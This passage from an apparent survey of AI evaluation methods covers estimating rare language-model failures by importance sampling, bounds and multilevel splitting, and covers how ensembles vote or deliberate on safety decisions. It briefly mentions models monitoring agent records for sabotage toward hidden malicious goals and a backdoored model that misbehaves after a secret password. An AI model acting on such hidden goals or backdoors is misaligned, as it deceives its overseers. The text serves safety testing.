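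How far the forecast extends beyond the test also matters. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on sets up to about a thousand times as large as the test, and Kazdan and colleagues could not measure failure probabilities below about one in ten thousand. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion means extending the line by six powers of ten, twice as far as anyone in these studies checked. Jones and colleagues argue that this takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They are right about the distance on the plot, but a larger deployment is also more likely to include kinds of prompt that the test lacked.

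Developers have some ways to narrow the gap between a small test and deployment. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation by OpenAI that estimates how often behaviours occur on prompts like those in real use, though it too loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough. Jones and colleagues propose continuing the forecast after release, using the highest failure probability seen so far to track how close the model is to a failure. The data would then include new kinds of prompt as users send them, and the developer could update the forecast before the service grows further. The developer would still need to estimate very small failure probabilities for many prompts, which takes a lot of computation with ordinary repeated runs.

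## Estimating rare failures by directed sampling

Measuring a small failure probability takes far more runs than showing that it lies below some limit. If each run fails with probability $p$, the standard error of the observed rate over $n$ runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For small $p$, a tester who wants a standard error of $\varepsilon$ therefore needs

$$n\approx\frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If $p$ is $10^{-4}$ and the tester accepts a standard error of a tenth of that, or $10^{-5}$, the tester needs a million runs. Those runs would contain about a hundred failures, which is the number needed for a standard error of 10% of $p$, however rare the failure is. If the system failed once in a million runs, the tester would need a hundred million runs.

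When failures are rare, nearly all ordinary runs end safely and add little information. Directed sampling does most of its runs under conditions where failures are common, then corrects the estimated failure rate so that it still applies to the real system.

### Which probability is small

The methods estimate different things. A tester might want the chance that the shop's refund agent wrongly denies one particular message, in which case the prompt is fixed and only the agent's random draws vary. The tester might instead want the share of all customers' messages that the agent wrongly denies, which also depends on what customers write. Or the shop might want the average loss in the worst 1% of its refund cases, from the first message to the payment. That figure measures the severity of a whole workflow's outcomes, not a probability.

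The first two are easy to confuse because both can be "one in 10,000". But a rate of one in 10,000 across all messages may come from a few messages that always fail, as with model B.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws replies from a different distribution, in which failures are common. Each reply gets a weight, which is its probability under the real system, $P(x)$, divided by its probability under the sampling distribution, $Q(x)$. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if reply $x$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. For $k$ replies drawn from $Q$, the estimated failure probability is

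$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.0001, and a sampling model gives the same harmful replies, in the same proportions, with probability 0.2. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. If 100 of 500 sampled replies are harmful, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. It would take 1.25 million runs of the real model to reach the same precision.

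Real cases are less favourable because the weights vary. A reply's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, so if the two models' probabilities differ by only 2% at every token, a 200-token reply can have a weight anywhere from about 0.02 to 52. A few heavily weighted replies can then dominate the estimate. The sampling model should therefore fail often but otherwise stay close to the real one. The ideal sampling distribution would contain only the real system's failures, in their true proportions, but calculating its probabilities requires the failure rate that the tester is trying to estimate.

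The worst errors occur when the sampling model rarely or never produces a kind of failure that the real model does produce. Suppose the real model also gives a second kind of harmful reply with probability 0.0003, raising the true failure probability to 0.0004, but the sampling model gives it only once in a million draws. A test of 500 draws has a 99.95% chance of containing no reply of the second kind, so the tester would almost certainly still report about 0.0001, with a standard error of 9%. If one does appear, its weight of 300 raises the estimate to about 60%. The method is unbiased on average over all such tests, but any single estimate is likely to be far off. If the sampling model never produces the second kind, even the average is too low.

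A common safeguard is to take some draws from the real system. If 10% of the draws come from it, no weight can exceed 10, and one reply of the second kind would raise the estimate to only about 2%. However, 500 draws would still include no reply of that kind 98% of the time.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without adding any attacks. The researchers first ran each request 10,000 times on five small open models to get reference rates.

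| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column, like all any-of-k rates, is very sensitive to the judge's false alarms. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one safe reply in 10,000, at least for that model.

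The researchers then used importance sampling, drawing 1,000 replies per request from an altered version of each model that complied more often and weighting the replies to correct for the alteration. Most of the estimates were close to the reference rates. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about $10^{-4}$. The reduction was largest for the rarest behaviour. In a further test on harmless but leading questions, the method helped more with estimating rates of flattery of the user than of made-up facts, which were more common.

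The claim about 500 samples doesn't mean that they can replace a million runs. At a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, the 10,000 reference runs contain one failure on average, so the standard error of the measured rate is as large as the rate itself. The comparison also left out requests with no failures in the reference runs, which makes the remaining reference rates too high on average when failures are this rare. The 500 weighted samples may be more accurate than the 10,000 plain runs, but the comparison can't show this. Much smaller estimates, such as $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, were not checked against any reference runs.

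Even an exact figure for one prompt may be a poor predictor of the figure for another. Another model paraphrased each request 25 times, with no attempt to make it more effective at drawing harmful replies. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was $1.3\times10^{-7}$ in the original wording and 0.28 in the most harmful paraphrase. Plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates drew harmful replies sooner.

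The tests covered single replies from models that don't write a reasoning trace. The researchers also give formulas for traces and conversations, in which the weight becomes a product over all the text the model writes. Longer text makes the weights vary more, so the saving may well shrink for agents.

### A lower bound without sampling error

Importance sampling gives an estimate that can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on the failure probability of a fixed prompt. It treats all possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a partial reply is the product of the token probabilities along its branch.

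Suppose the first three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05, and the text is already harmful. The judge must count every continuation as harmful too, so the failure probability is at least 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.0001. Each further harmful branch adds its probability to this lower bound. A program chooses which branches to explore using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A bad choice wastes computation but can't make the bound false.

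In experiments with a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens, plain sampling found no failures, while the tree search usually gave a lower bound above zero. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, the lower bound was $4\times10^{-7}$. The upper bound, which came from plain sampling, was 5.2%, so the range for the true failure probability spanned about five orders of magnitude.

A lower bound can show that a model fails too often, but not that it is safe. Some of the bounds are also too small to matter. One for Phi-4 was $3.6\times10^{-34}$, and at that rate ten billion runs a day since the beginning of the universe would almost certainly have produced no failure. The proof also depends on the judge's definition of harm. In most of the experiments, the judge only checked for any of three listed terms, so the bounds apply to how often those terms appear.

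### Failures that cluster on a few prompts

Importance sampling also works on a population of prompts if the tester knows how likely each prompt is. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used school maths questions with interchangeable names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each question. They counted a failure when the majority of several answers to the same question were wrong. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or ten failures in a million, compared with a thousand at 99.9%.

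The failures clustered on particular values. In a question about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. A program can learn such patterns by drawing versions of the question evenly at first, noting which values occur in the failures, and drawing those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it estimates the failure rate with the usual weights. It also includes some draws from the original population to guard against missing failures.

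The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one question with votes of 16 answers. With the same settings, the savings on the model's other three questions were factors of 1.0, 5.3 and 11.5. With votes of four answers, the saving on the first question fell to a factor of 1.06. Larger votes remove scattered mistakes and leave the clustered ones, which are easier to target. Kim and colleagues count a whole vote as one inference, so the savings don't account for the extra computation needed to produce 16 answers instead of four.

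Despite the title, most of the failure rates they estimated were 0.01% or higher, at least ten times the five-nines level. For some pairs of model and question, they found no failures and could give only the ordinary upper bound of 0.00053%. They also reused 16 to 40 stored answers to each question, so an error that a model makes once in a thousand attempts at a question would usually not appear among them. The approach should suit safety tests with similar patterns, such as a refusal that fails for one drug name, but they tested it only on maths.

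### Multilevel splitting

A tester who has seen no failures can't learn where they cluster, but may still be able to tell which replies came closest. *Multilevel splitting* uses a graded score to approach the failure in stages. The tester defines a series of events $E_1,\dots,E_5$, each one part of the event before it, with the rare failure as the last. Its probability is then

$$P(E_5)=P(E_1)\,P(E_2\mid E_1)\,P(E_3\mid E_2)\,P(E_4\mid E_3)\,P(E_5\mid E_4)$$

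If each of the five factors is 0.1, the failure has a probability of $10^{-5}$, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of 0.1.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies this method to two failures that waste computing power: replies of more than 20,000 tokens and replies that consist almost entirely of repetition. The program runs 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe replies. The lowest severity score among those replies becomes the first level. The program then makes small random changes to these prompts to get 900 new ones, rejecting any change that produces a reply scoring below the level. A further acceptance rule keeps the prompts in the proportions they had in the original population. The program repeats the selection and the changes until enough replies count as failures.

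One test for repetition in Qwen3-14B passed three levels, and about 41% of the last set were failures, which gave an estimate of $0.1^3\times0.41$, or 0.041%, from 3,700 runs. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would have found one or two failures. Five levels would take 4,600 runs, and the standard error would be at least 21%, because each level adds error and modified copies of one prompt tend to resemble each other. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to be that precise.

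The five-level calculation goes beyond the researchers' tests, which used at most four levels. Their smallest estimate was about $2\times10^{-4}$, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method agreed well with plain sampling in the four settings where they compared the two, but they make no claim about its accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

The probabilities also apply to an artificial set of prompts. The program builds each prompt from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a small model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Changing the small model could change the result by a factor of up to 100. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and to 0.9% of those built from another model's. The researchers say the figures allow comparisons on a common set of prompts but don't estimate how often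 users would see the behaviour.

Splitting needs a score that rises before the failure happens. Reply length does this, but if a judge gives every refusal a zero, the refusals can't be ranked. Testing for harmful replies would therefore require a score for how close each refusal came to compliance, and prompts with high scores would have to be near the prompts that fail.

### Low probability estimation

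Wu and Hilton (2024) first stated the general problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and called it *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare for plain sampling. They use greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the inputs.

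They tested the methods on models of one, two and four layers, small enough that the true probabilities could be measured. Each input distribution produced random tokens modelled on a source such as Python code or English text, and the rare event was the model picking one particular token next. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method 65,536 model calls.

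Two of the four methods were forms of importance sampling that search for inputs likely to produce the token. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated from it. One of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD.

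Wu and Hilton still wanted methods that don't need to find a failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the outputs as random gives the right probability immediately. A model that misbehaves only after a secret password would pose a similar problem.

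In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined these results. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester in practice doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

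They also added a new method that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of prompts. When overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were treated as much worse, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but it was largest for the rarest events, where it could lead to many false alarms.

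The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of its estimates were far too low where that distribution fit the tail poorly. Both studies used tiny models and single-token events, so they don't show which method would work for estimating how often a large model writes a harmful paragraph.

### The worst outcomes of a workflow

An agent that works in several steps may rarely reach the step that causes its worst results. If the evaluator can restart the workflow at any step, they can run that step more often. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) works out how many runs each step should get when estimating conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean over the worst share of outcomes.

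For each step $g$, they calculate an influence $\sigma_g$, which measures how much the randomness in that step affects the final estimate. If step $g$ gets a share $w_g$ of $N$ runs, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g\frac{\sigma_g^2}{w_g}$$

The error is smallest when the shares are proportional to the influences. For two steps with influences of 9 and 1, the best split is 90% to 10%, which reduces the error by 39% compared with an even split.

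The evaluator doesn't know the influences in advance, so they estimate them from a small pilot test. If the pilot misses a rare but serious outcome, the step that causes it gets too few runs. This happened in workflows where a language model answered an exam question and then reviewed its answer several times. With six calls per workflow, Tail-Influence Sampling had a larger error than an even split of runs for two of the six models. Bourigault and colleagues therefore recommend an "anchored" version, which averages the calculated shares of runs with shares based on how often the workflow visits each step. This version cut the error to between 6% and 9% of the error from an even split.

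The comparison with complete runs was more mixed. For Phi-4-mini on financial questions with six calls, the anchored version's error was 29% to 64% of that of complete runs. With three calls, complete runs did better for Qwen3-4B, which rarely made mistakes. All these tests drew from recorded outcome probabilities, so they don't account for the extra work of restarting a live workflow.

When failures are very rare, focusing on the tail may make no difference. Suppose 1% of runs fail and score 0, while the rest score 1. The worst 10% of runs then consist of all the failures plus some perfect runs, so their mean changes only when the overall mean does. Bourigault and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the best allocation for the tail is the same as for the ordinary mean. To study how severe such failures are, an evaluator has to choose a tail smaller than the failure rate.

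### What access each method needs

| Method | Quantity | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks* | Rare replies to a fixed prompt | The model's weights |
| Tree search by Nazeri and colleagues | Lower bound for a fixed prompt | Token probabilities, plus activations to guide the search |
| Importance sampling by Kim and colleagues | Rare failures in a population of prompts | Replies, correct answers and the probability of each prompt |
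| Splitting in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails* | Rare failures in a constructed population | Replies and a graded score |
| Importance sampling by Wu and Hilton | Rare failures in a population of prompts | The model's weights and the probability of each input |
| QLD, and splitting by Parulekar and Liu | Rare failures in a population of prompts | Activations |
| Tail-Influence Sampling | Severe outcomes of a workflow | The ability to restart at a chosen step |

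Outside evaluators of a commercial model can often see only its replies. They can use the methods of Kim and colleagues and of *Quantifying Behavioral Tails*, but neither study tested harmful content. For rare harmful replies to a fixed prompt, they still have to rely on plain sampling unless the developer gives them more access or runs the directed test itself. *Estimating Tail Risks* suggests that future versions of its method might need only token probabilities and the ability to supply the start of a reply, which a developer could provide without handing over the weights.

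## Ensembles that return one answer

The tests described so far mostly treat the system as one model. In an ensemble, the rule that combines the members' outputs affects both how often the system fails and how much an evaluator can learn about why it gave its answer.

### Ways to combine outputs

The simplest ensemble samples one model several times and returns the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*. Other ensembles take a vote across different models, in the hope that models with different training make different mistakes. Both methods count only the final answers. A log may keep the members' reasoning traces, but the vote produces only a tally, such as four to one, without any reasons.

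A vote can also give some members more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that equal weights are best if the members are equally accurate and, given the right answer, make their mistakes independently. If their accuracies differ, the best weight on a yes-or-no question is $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, where $x$ is the member's accuracy. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and two others 70% of the time. Their weights are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85, so the first model outvotes the other two even when they agree. With equal weights, the ensemble would be right 89% of the time, less often than the first model alone.

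Other ensembles use a scorer, often another language model, to rate the outputs and return the best one. That output keeps its whole trace, but the other members' traces are lost, along with any objections in them. A score alone doesn't explain why the scorer preferred that output.

In *synthesis*, another model reads the members' replies and writes a new one. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the members proposers and the final model the summarizer. The final answer has only one trace, the summarizer's. That trace can leave out a member's objection, combine two members' points into an argument that neither made, or end in an answer that no member proposed.

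In *deliberation*, the members read one another's messages and can change their answers before they agree or vote. They all work on the same question, unlike a team of agents that divides up a task. The transcript records the arguments, but it doesn't show whether a member changed its answer because of an argument or simply followed the others.

### What a vote can gain

Suppose an ensemble has $n$ members, with $n$ odd, and each gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $e$, independently of the others. The majority is wrong with probability

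$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}e^k(1-e)^{n-k}$$

If five members each make errors 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong 0.86% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that this figure falls towards zero as the ensemble grows, provided each member is right more than half the time. But if all five always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single member.

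The table shows how much the result depends on which errors coincide. Every member has an error rate of 10% in every row.

| How the five members' errors coincide | Error rate of the majority |
|---|---|
| Never more than two wrong at once | 0% |
| Independent | 0.86% |
| Identical on half the questions, independent on the rest | 5.4% |
| Identical on all questions | 10% |
| Always exactly three wrong at once, in varying combinations | 16.7% |

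In the last row, the ensemble errs more often than any of its members, because each of its mistakes comes from just enough wrong votes to win. An evaluator who knows only that each member errs 10% of the time therefore can't tell whether voting helps.

Self-consistency is particularly weak here because its samples for any one prompt are independent draws with the same failure probability. Voting therefore reduces failures if that probability is below one half and increases them if it is above. A failure probability of 60% becomes 68% with five votes and about 98% with 101. With five votes, Model A from the section on scores, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, would fail about once in 100,000 decisions. Model B, which always fails on one prompt in a hundred, would still have a mean failure rate of 1%.

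An evaluator should also ask whether a majority is the right threshold. Suppose each of five independent models wrongly allows 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones. If the system allows an action only when all five agree, it lets through one dangerous action in 100,000 but refuses 41% of the harmless ones. Under majority rule, it makes the wrong decision on 0.86% of each.

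### How often models share errors

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly cause serious harm if a doctor acted on them, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error. The models answered under six conditions, including one with no reference material and one with retrieved articles.

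Across eight of the models, with up to 20 samples per question and no reference material, self-consistency raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%. Four ensembles of three different models each did better than the average of all 34 models, but on average they were slightly less accurate and made slightly more high-risk errors than their best member.

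Wind and colleagues call it a *synchronized failure* when all three members choose the same wrong option. This happened on 5.9% of questions without reference material and 6.5% with retrieved articles. The average model erred on 26.5% of questions without reference material. Three independent models with that error rate would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong option even less often. In the worst case, an ensemble of three large models with retrieved articles gave 26 wrong answers, 18 of them unanimous. A hospital that sent only split votes to a doctor would have missed those 18 errors.

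All 34 models got the same two questions wrong, so no vote among them could have given the right answer to either. On one of these questions, 33 of the models made a high-risk error. Better information helped far more than extra votes. When the models received short explanations written by clinicians, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so these figures are an upper limit on what good reference material could achieve. The study used multiple-choice questions, and the rate of shared errors may differ for refusals or for actions by agents.

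Ensembles of judges have a similar problem. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three from the five most accurate small judge models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. The paper attributes the small gain to errors that the judges share. The design effect for repeated runs applies here too, so if the judges' errors are almost perfectly correlated, three judges provide little more information than one.

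Voting may add little accuracy because members share errors or because their votes scatter over many answers. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) reports that voting among 20 members improved accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points over the best single model on 1,500 clinical cases. With more than 100 possible diseases, the votes scattered instead of gathering on the right one. Telling these explanations apart requires each member's answer to each question.

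### When models discuss before answering

Deliberation makes the members less independent on purpose. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested whether it can still help, using small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. Then one model from each company exchanged short messages in a simulated chat room for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. In three of the four studies, each model then answered alone again.

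The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of AI agents' work, and forecast 44 results of the 2026 football World Cup. In all four studies, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the averages of their members' first answers. For the disk estimates, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164. For the World Cup, the discussing groups' forecasts were more accurate than the independent ones for 31 of the 44 results, and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a prediction market's.

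The sabotage study is the closest to safety work. The models rated each of the 50 records for suspicion from 0 to 10, and half of the records showed an agent pursuing a hidden malicious goal. Discussion improved the ratings in 19 of the 25 sabotage cases. It did not make the models noticeably more suspicious of harmless agents, whose highest average rating was 2.7 before discussion and 2.8 after.

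Some of the paper's significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparisons of large crowds give p-values as small as $10^{-83}$, but they use repeated subsamples of the same answers, so taking more subsamples would shrink the p-values further. The case-by-case comparison for the World Cup, with a p-value of 0.0016, is more reliable.

Discussion brought no significant gain to groups of three copies of one model in the two studies that tried them, so its benefit seems to depend on differences between the members. The best single model also beat the discussing group in three of the four studies. Google's model was best on the jars and the World Cup, and Anthropic's was best on the papers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues argue that nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best. But a developer with labelled examples of the actual task often could, and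 should then compare the ensemble with that model.

Other results are less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title. In *SLMJury*, every debate between judges did 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points worse than its strongest participant alone.

Discussion can also leave little record of the original disagreement. The messages in the chat rooms averaged seven words. In the sabotage study, 417 of the 447 final individual ratings exactly matched the group's agreed value. An evaluator who saw only a group's final ratings might mistake one group decision for three independent confirmations.

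### The discursive dilemma

Voting can also make an ensemble's answer contradict its members' reasons. Suppose three models vote on whether to allow an agent's action, and the rule is to allow it only if the user is authorised and the action is reversible.

| | Is the user authorised? | Is the action reversible? | Allow the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
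| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model applies the rule correctly to its own premises. The ensemble refuses the action by two votes to one if the models vote on the conclusion, but allows it if they vote on each premise and the system then applies the rule.

Kornhauser and Sager described this pattern in 1986 in courts with several judges, where it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2018) gives a common version, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2001), List and Pettit treated the pattern as a general problem, now often called the *discursive dilemma*, and proved an impossibility theorem about it.

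The theorem shows that no procedure can always combine the members' judgments on connected questions like these into one complete and consistent set while meeting three conditions. The conditions are that the procedure accepts any combination of consistent judgments from the members, treats all members equally, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

No voting rule of this kind is therefore guaranteed to give an ensemble consistent reasons. This doesn't mean that ensembles are usually inconsistent, or that a refusal or an approval in the example is wrong. A designer can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. The ensemble can vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which gives up the third condition. It can also adopt all the judgments of one fixed member, which gives up treating the members equally.

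The first condition can also fail harmlessly if the members' disagreements follow a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the paradox disappears if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side and all those who answer no are on the other. Models that differ only in how cautious they are might fit this pattern, but the three models in the example don't fit it in any order.

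According to Grandi, majority voting can never break a rule whose conditions each link at most two questions. "Allow only if the user is authorised" is such a condition. Every model that votes to allow the action also votes that the user is authorised, so if a majority votes to allow it, a majority also votes that the user is authorised. Majority voting can break the other half of the rule, "if the user is authorised and the action is reversible, allow it", which links three questions.

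When a rule requires two conditions, voting on the conclusion can therefore refuse an action that voting on the premises would allow, but never the reverse. If either condition were enough, voting on the conclusion would be the more permissive method. The next table compares the two methods' error rates for the original rule, assuming that each of the three models has an independent 90% chance of judging each premise correctly.

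| True situation | Vote on the conclusion | Vote on the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised and reversible (should allow) | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Authorised but irreversible (should refuse) | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Neither (should refuse) | 0.03% | 0.08% |

Voting on the premises produces far fewer wrong refusals and slightly more wrong approvals. Which method is better depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal. A test report should state which method the system uses, because the members' answers alone don't determine the outcome.

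### Whose reasons are the ensemble's?

Suppose the three models vote on the conclusion and refuse, and the user asks why. A useful rationale should at least identify what would have changed the answer.

One option is to use a single member's trace. In model 2's trace, the user is authorised but the action can't be undone. This correctly implies that the result would change if model 2 were shown that the action is reversible. But it leaves out that the result would also change if model 3 accepted that the user is authorised, and it relies on the claim that the action can't be undone, which the other two models rejected.

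Another model could write a combined account, such as "refused because of doubts about authorisation and reversibility". This sounds more complete, but no model had both doubts. It could also lead the user to think they must resolve both, when resolving either would be enough.

Separate majorities of the ensemble judge that the user is authorised and that the action is reversible. These judgements would explain an approval, so they can't be the rationale for a refusal. They would correctly explain the ensemble's decision if it had voted on the premises.

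The last candidate is the whole distribution of reasons: one model had no objection, one objected to irreversibility and one objected to the lack of authorisation. Together with the voting rule, this predicts both ways of changing the answer, so it does best on this test. But it doesn't give the user a single reason, and it could be long if the ensemble has many members. It also assumes that each trace includes the considerations that decided that model's answer.

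The distribution can also reveal a correct answer that depends on a mistake. Suppose the user is authorised and the action is irreversible. The ensemble was right to refuse, but model 3 voted to refuse because of two errors. If a developer corrects model 3's authorisation check, the model will vote to allow the action, and the ensemble will approve it. A test that recorded only the correct refusal would give no warning of this.

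### Combining the steps as well as the answers

In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a method that keeps much more of the distribution than a vote does. Four open models each write three traces. Another model breaks every trace into steps and records which steps support which. The program then merges steps that mean the same thing, producing one graph for all twelve traces.

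Each step gets a weight. For a stated fact, this is the share of traces that contain it. For a later step $c$, it is

$$W(c)=\alpha(c)\,\max_h \phi(h)$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of traces that contain the step, $h$ is a set of premises that some trace gives for it, and $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of those premises. If eight of the twelve traces contain a step and its best-supported set of premises averages 0.5, the step's weight is 0.33. The answer with the highest weight wins.

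If each model's answer in the refusal example rests directly on its two premises, the weight for allowing the action is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22, and the weight for refusing is 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.33. The method therefore returns a refusal, as does the vote on the conclusion. But if the traces that end in refusal mention only the condition that failed, the weight for refusing falls to 2/3 × 1/3, which is also 0.22, and the method breaks the tie by counting votes. The result can depend on how fully the models write out their reasons.

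On seven benchmarks covering law, science, medicine, stories and logic, the method was right 69.4% of the time. Majority voting scored 69.0%, and two methods in which models read one another's answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%. The method used 4.1 times as many tokens as voting. It helped most on tied votes, which made up 5.3% of cases. It chose correctly in 49.4% of these, compared with 40.9% for a random choice. The size of that gain is uncertain, with an interval of 0.4 to 16.9 percentage points.

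The graph mainly helps the reader. In one tax question, eight of the twelve traces wrongly assumed that a woman named Alice was the taxpayer, while four read the relationship correctly. A vote would show only the eight-to-four split, but the graph shows the step where the traces diverge. In a study, 18 student volunteers found such steps about equally well with graphs (82%), vote tallies accompanied by the traces (82%) and debate transcripts (79%). They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs, 5.1 with the tallies and 4.4 with the transcripts, and 14 of the 18 preferred the graphs. The study measured how well they followed the reasoning, but not whether they would reject a wrong answer.

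The graphs aren't exact records of the traces either. Volunteers judged 64% of a sample of extracted steps to be fully grounded in the original text and another 32% partly grounded. Parulekar and colleagues stress that support for a step is "corroboration, not verification". A false assumption gets a high weight if most models make it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, try to check the reasoning instead of counting support for it. Their program, AgentAuditor, arranges the traces as a tree, with shared steps as the trunk and disagreements as branches. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the better evidence. The researchers trained the auditor on cases with known answers so that it wouldn't simply follow the larger group.

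On four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, AgentAuditor's accuracy was about 3.2 percentage points higher than voting's. The gain came from questions where the majority was wrong but at least one trace was right. Voting gets all of these wrong by definition, while AgentAuditor got 65% of them right on a set of school maths problems and 82% on a set of competition problems. It also overruled some correct majorities, keeping 97% of them on the first set and 92% on the second.

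The method can't recover an answer that no trace contains, so it would do little for the radiology questions that all 34 models got wrong. The improvement was only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points for the strongest model tested, an open model with 7 billion parameters that already scored about 93% with voting. The auditor is also a new source of error in safety decisions. In the refusal example, it could wrongly approve the irreversible action even though two of the three models had refused.

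### Testing the members or the whole system

Testing the members separately isn't enough to establish the safety of an ensemble. As the earlier table showed, five members with 10% error rates can produce a majority error rate anywhere from 0% to 16.7%. If the ensemble uses a simple vote, an evaluator can give every member the same prompts, record each answer and calculate what the vote would have been. The evaluator can also use these records to compare a majority rule with a unanimity rule without new runs.

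This shortcut doesn't work for synthesis or deliberation, because the final answer depends on text that the system writes only when the members are combined. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, two proposers give answers that are individually unrelated to the truth, and the summarizer has a clue of its own. The correct answer is yes exactly when an odd number of these three signals are yes. The summarizer is always right with these two proposers, but at most 90% accurate with any other pair from the pool. In their experiments with competition maths problems, the proposer that helped the summarizer most was sometimes weak on its own, and adding an inaccurate proposer could make the ensemble worse.

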